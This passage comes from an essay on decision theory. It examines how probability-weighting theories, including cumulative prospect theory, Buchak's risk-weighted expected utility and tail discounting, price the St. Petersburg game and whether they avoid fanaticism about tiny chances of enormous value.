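The low price comes from a peculiarity of the infinite sum. The constant a cancels out of the decision weight of every prize after the first. Only a best prize would keep it, and the full game has no best prize. The decision weights therefore add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The missing 0.1 returns as soon as the game has a cap:

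| Largest prize | Expected value | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $32 | $6 | $6.77 |
| 2^10 dollars (about $1,000) | $11 | $53 |
| 2^20 dollars (about $1 million) | $21 | $39,000 |
| 2^30 dollars (about $1.1 billion) | $31 | $40 million |
| No limit | Infinite | $6.29 |

In the fourth row, the top prize has a weight of just over 0.1 and a value of (2^30)^0.7 = 2^21, or about 2.1 million. Their product is about 210,000, and the other prizes add less than 4. Raising 210,000 to the power 1/0.7 gives about 40 million.

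The capped game never pays more than the full game and sometimes pays less, yet this person would pay $40 million for the capped game and about $6 for the full one. Cumulative weights were supposed to rule out such choices. Changing the numbers does not help, since any positive a gives the top prize of every capped game a weight of at least a, and the price then rises in proportion to the cap. In an appendix, Sejdiu dismisses capped games as a defence of CPT, calling the move "grasping at straws", but tests only continuous weighting functions, not a + bp. Sejdiu treats a price of $2,900 for the billion-dollar game as absurd, and by that standard the discontinuous function does far worse than the one it is meant to replace.

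The conflict can also be avoided another way, because it depends on the common ratio effect continuing all the way down to zero. The equal-mean pairs described above go no lower than a chance of 0.001. A continuous weighting function could follow the 1992 curve down to 1/1,024 and then fall to zero in a straight line. It would still predict the riskier choice at p = 0.002, and with α = 0.88 it would price the full game at about $160. A steeper fall below 1/1,024 would reduce the price further, but never below $31. The game capped at $1,024 is already worth $31, which depends only on chances of 1/512 or more, and under a continuous weighting function the full game must be worth at least as much. To get closer to the few dollars people bid, a repair would have to change the value function or the weights of chances that experimenters can easily test.

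## Whether reweighting probabilities can avoid fanaticism

A theory can give the St. Petersburg game a sensible price, as several of the repairs do, and still let tiny chances of enormous prizes dominate other decisions. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite prize such that getting it with that probability is better than the sure good. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in 2022. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call almost the same property recklessness.

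*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) gives the example of a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research is worth a billion lives in expectation, so expected value theory recommends it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Fanaticism implies that the donor should still choose the research at any lower probability, if the possible future is large enough.

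### Why a finite price is not enough

The definition of fanaticism concerns a single finite prize, so a theory can satisfy it and still give the St. Petersburg game a finite value. With v(x) = ln(1 + x) and true probabilities, the game is worth about $4.28. Yet a 2^−20 chance of a prize, about one in a million, beats a sure dollar if the prize is more than about 2^1,048,576 dollars, a number with over 315,000 digits. This is fanatical because the definition requires only that some prize be large enough. But nobody could offer that prize, so a person with this value function would almost never behave fanatically in practice.

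For rank-dependent theories the argument is short. A chance p of x, otherwise nothing, has the value w(p)v(x), so it beats a sure sum s if

v(x) > v(s) / w(p).

For any sure gain and any probability p with w(p) above zero, if v has no ceiling, some prize x is large enough that a gamble with probability p of winning x ranks above the sure gain. Every rank-dependent theory with an unbounded value function and a positive weight on every positive probability is therefore fanatical. Of the repairs to the value and weighting functions, only a ceiling on the value function avoids this. Requiring α to be smaller than γ does not, and neither does a weighting function that has a finite slope at zero, falls faster than p, or jumps at zero.

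Any rank-dependent theory that gives the St. Petersburg game infinite value is fanatical, because it can do so only if v is unbounded and every chance has some weight.

### How large the prize has to be

With a power value function, the prize must be more than w(p)^(−1/α) times the sure sum. The table shows this multiple under expected value, expected utility with α = 0.88, and CPT with the 1992 parameters.

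| Chance of the prize | Expected value | Expected utility | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 (about 1 in 1,000) | 1,024 | 2,600 | 125 |
| 2^−20 (about 1 in 1 million) | 1.05 million | 6.9 million | 15,000 |
| 2^−40 (about 1 in 1 trillion) | 1.1 trillion | 48 trillion | 222 million |

Someone who maximizes expected value would need a prize of $1.05 billion to give up a sure $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Under cumulative prospect theory, a $15 million prize is enough. The 1992 weighting function therefore makes long shots more attractive, which worsens fanaticism.

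The same is true of parameters that give the St. Petersburg game a finite price. With Camerer and Ho's estimates, a prize with probability 2^−20 must be about 1.3 billion times the sure sum to match it, which is more cautious than expected value. This caution comes entirely from their strongly concave value function, which would require a prize 19 quadrillion times the sure sum if combined with true probabilities.

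### Weighting as a rule for rational choice

Although CPT is descriptive, the argument from w(p)v(x) applies to any theory with this structure, including one meant as advice, because it doesn't depend on evidence about people. The experimental estimates, however, don't show how people ought to choose. If students overweight a 5 percent chance, it does not follow that anyone should.

Lara Buchak proposed such a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, in a 2013 book. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes it as formally identical to Quiggin's 1982 theory but with a normative interpretation. Buchak argues that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to the better outcomes of a gamble, just as they may differ in what they value. A cautious person can therefore use a weighting function that lowers every probability between 0 and 1, such as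 w(p) = p². If value is linear in money, this function makes an even chance of $100 worth only $25.

This person gives the St. Petersburg game a value of

2 + (2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 + 8 × 1/64 + …) = 2 + (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 dollars.

If the game pays 4^n dollars instead, the sum becomes 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + …, which is infinite. The theory is also still fanatical, because a large enough prize at any tiny probability is preferred to any sure amount. A probability p of winning x is worth p²x, so at p = 2^−20 the prize must be more than 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, times the sure amount. That is about a million times the prize required under expected value.

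Setting w(p) to zero for the smallest chances would avoid fanaticism, but Buchak's theory requires w to be strictly increasing. An improvement in any possible outcome gives the person a better chance of getting what they want, so it should count for something. This requirement makes the theory fanatical whenever utility is unbounded.

A ceiling on utility would also avoid fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that it is harder to justify in Buchak's theory than in expected utility theory, where one can interpret it as extreme caution about large gains. Buchak's weighting function already represents a person's attitude to risk, so the ceiling looks like a claim that outcomes themselves almost stop getting better.

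Easwaran generalises the theory by letting the weights run over any interval of numbers instead of 0 to 1. A finite interval changes nothing, because rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change any comparison between gambles. An infinite interval allows the worst outcome to have infinite weight while every other outcome has some finite weight. A person who uses such weights prefers the gamble with the better worst outcome, and considers the other outcomes only if the worst outcomes are equal.

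Putting infinite weight on the worst outcome avoids fanaticism as defined, since a sure dollar always beats a gamble that might pay nothing. But the person would also take one cent for sure over a 99.9999 percent chance of $1 million. The protection also disappears once the safer option carries any risk of paying nothing. With one of Easwaran's functions, w(p) = −ln(1 − p), the person would give up a 99 percent chance of $100 for a 2^−20 chance of any prize above about $483 million. With infinite weight on the best outcome instead, the person would prefer any chance of $101, however small, to a sure $100.

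### Ignoring the smallest chances

A more direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore tiny chances. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea. Its main attraction is that it rejects long shots without limiting how good an outcome can be. Barrett adds that it also deals with the problem of infinite goods. Nobody can be certain that an infinitely good outcome is impossible, so a fanatic seems bound to pursue one, however large the finite loss.

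Ignoring each outcome whose probability is below some threshold fails when a gamble has so many slightly different outcomes that all of them fall below it, leaving nothing to evaluate. Tail discounting avoids this because its threshold applies to the combined probability of the best outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas treat the worst outcomes the same way, and use the ignored outcomes only to break ties.

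Suppose the threshold is 2^−20 and value is linear in money. The chance of winning at least 2^22 dollars in the St. Petersburg game is 2^−21, so the person ignores those prizes. The remaining 21 prizes contribute one dollar each, so the game is worth $21. It is still worth $21 if the largest prize is capped at 2^30 dollars, whereas CPT with the 1992 parameters gives that capped game a price of $2,900.

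The choice of threshold has little effect on this price. Barrett mentions three proposals: 1 in 10,000 from Buffon in 1777, 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet in 1785, and Monton's 1 in two quadrillion. They give prices of about $14, $18 and $51. Monton's threshold is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, but its price is less than four times as large. The choice is crucial, however, in a decision about a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, which Buffon's threshold excludes and Monton's does not.

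Any exact threshold also produces strange results for probabilities close to it. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. And slightly above the threshold, tail discounting with unbounded value still favors long shots, because for any sure good, some finite prize at that probability is better.

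Barrett responds to the charge that any particular threshold is arbitrary by saying that the threshold should be vague. "Negligible" may work like "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. This response is reasonable, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide about a probability in the vague region.

### Fanatical, timid or non-transitive

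The difficulty at the threshold is one case of a more general problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person with one year left to live. The devil offers to trade that year for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the possible years by ten and lowers their probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the day.

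Each trade looks like an improvement, but the whole series looks like a terrible mistake. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must therefore have at least one of three properties:

- It is fanatical.
- It is timid, meaning that in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

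The proof uses the same steps as the devil's offers. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any chance above zero, so by transitivity the final long shot is better than the original sure thing. A similar chain links the common ratio effect to an infinite price.

CPT with the 1992 parameters accepts all of the devil's trades if its value function applies to years of life. The first one multiplies the value by 7.6 and reduces the weight by only about 2.3 percent. More generally, a theory that assigns each gamble a single number cannot be non-transitive, so every such theory is either fanatical or timid:

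| Theory | Price of the St. Petersburg game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Infinite | Fanatical |
| CPT, 1992 parameters | Infinite | Fanatical |
| CPT, Camerer and Ho's parameters | $19 | Fanatical |
| Buchak's theory, w(p) = p², linear value | $3 | Fanatical |
| CPT, De Giorgi and Hens's bounded value function | $3.82 | Timid |
| Tail discounting below 2^−20, linear value | $21 | Timid |

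A fanatical theory gives the lowest price in the table. Easwaran's version with infinite weight on the worst outcome is timid, because someone following it would refuse the devil's first trade, though they would accept the later trades if they already faced some risk of immediate death.

Beckstead and Thomas use a rescue device to challenge timidity, which can seem the obvious choice because a slight fall in the chance of something enormously good is a serious loss. The device has a 10 percent chance of operating and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000, but with a 1 percent chance, if it operates, that it malfunctions and saves only 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, with the same chance of malfunction. If the device operates, each change almost certainly multiplies the lives saved by ten, and at worst saves one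 fewer person. After a thousand such changes, the device has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about these probabilities may have to prefer the original device, and so reject at least one of the changes.

Anyone who accepts fanaticism can construct a St. Petersburg game that is better than every prize it can pay. One chooses x₁ so that a half chance of x₁ is better than some starting prize, then x₂ so that a quarter chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. The game that pays x_n with probability 1/2^n is then better than each of its prizes. This resembles Cox and Sadiraj's construction for unbounded value functions, but it doesn't assume a rank-dependent theory. A fanatic therefore has to accept some paradoxical game, even if the original game is worth $3 to them.

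### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson and others argue that rejecting fanaticism violates separability, the principle that things a decision cannot affect should not change which option is better. Barrett presents the argument with five equally likely states. Each outcome is a number of happy lives, including distant lives that no one can influence.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
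| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus distant lives | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the distant lives included, the long shot gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 lives, and the sure thing gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The long shot is better by stochastic dominance, because it is at least as likely to reach any given number of lives and more likely to reach some numbers. If the distant lives should make no difference, the long shot must also be better without them. A one-in-five chance is not tiny, but the guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a version that works for any probability.

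Separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows this with the St. Petersburg game. Let W pay 2^n happy lives. Let X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but pay one life fewer, so W is better than either by stochastic dominance. If an extra coin lands heads, X pays 1 and Y pays one less than twice W's payoff. If it lands tails, the two are reversed. X and Y together therefore always pay twice what W pays. By separability, two copies of W should be better than X plus Y, but the totals are identical in every state.

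A fanatic can respond by restricting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Barrett objects that the reason for accepting separability, that unaffected places are irrelevant, applies equally to infinite gambles. This objection considerably weakens the fanatic's argument. But expected value theory still satisfies the restricted principle, while tail discounting can violate it in simple cases.

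Buchak's theory reweights probabilities, but it still leads to fanaticism if utility is unbounded. It also violates separability, which is one of the main arguments for fanaticism. Suppose w(p) = p² and value is linear in money. A sure $2.60 is then better than a coin toss that pays $10 on heads, which is worth $2.50. If the person will also receive $10 on tails whatever they choose, the toss guarantees $10, while the sure $2.60 becomes a gamble worth only $5.10. The preference reverses even though the same $10 on tails was added to both options.

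### Inconsistency over time

Petra Kosonen has also objected that ignoring small probabilities can lead people to pay for a choice and then pay to undo it. Barrett illustrates this with two boxes, one safe and one risky, and an unrealistically high threshold of 5 percent for ignoring probabilities. There is a 10 percent chance that both boxes are winners, in which case the safe box contains $1,000 and the risky one is equally likely to contain $1 million or nothing. Otherwise the safe box contains $10 and the risky one $20.

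At first, the risky box has only a 5 percent chance of containing $1 million. A person who ignores outcomes this unlikely values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109, and will pay to get the safe box. Then the person learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the risky box is better because its chance of containing $1 million is one half. If they are not, the risky box is still better because it contains $20 and the safe box contains $10. Either way, the person pays again to switch to the risky box, which was available for free at the beginning.

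Fanatics face a similar problem. Someone who owns a ticket for one St. Petersburg game will pay a little to exchange it for a ticket to an independent game with slightly higher prizes. After the new game pays out a finite amount, the person would give up any finite sum to have the first ticket back. Barrett concludes that inconsistency over time gives no reason to prefer fanaticism, and may count against it, since the possible loss has no limit.

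### When the background is uncertain

A theory that avoids fanaticism when the alternative is a sure good may not avoid it in other cases. Suppose the donor's research has a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 lives, but there is a 1 percent chance that those lives will exist whatever the donor does. The combined probability of that future is far above any plausible threshold, so tail discounting no longer excludes it, and the tiny increase in probability from the research counts in full.

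Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that when an act has only a tiny chance of affecting an outcome, that outcome usually has a substantial chance of happening anyway. For example, a voter's preferred candidate usually has a substantial chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance very slightly. In such cases tail discounting can be just as fanatical as expected value.

Barrett favours applying the discount to the difference an option makes instead of to the final outcome. The research then makes only a 10^−18 difference, which the donor can ignore. But this rule sometimes violates stochastic dominance, and it can produce cyclic preferences. With a 5 percent threshold, a person who is certain of $1 million will give up a 5 percent chance of it for a sure $50, and then another 5 percent for another $50. The total loss is now 10 percent, which is too large to ignore,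 so the person will pay to return to the original position.

Tarsney proves that any rule that rejects every tiny shift in probability has a problem of the following kind. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states and a person has $1,001 in each. A trade reduces the amount in one state to $1 and adds $1 in all the others. The next trade reduces a second state to $2 and again adds $1 everywhere else. Someone who always prefers a sure gain of $1 to a one-in-a-thousand shift towards a larger prize accepts every trade. After 1,000 trades, the person has $1,000 in every state, $1 less than at the start. Tarsney assumes only that preferences do not run in a circle, that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that every outcome could be improved.

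Tarsney proposes an alternative to fanaticism that lets people have incomplete preferences, so they need not rank every long shot against every sure good. They can then refuse many long shots, as long as their earlier choices do not commit them to accepting one. No weighting function can represent such preferences, because a theory that gives every gamble a number also ranks every pair of gambles.
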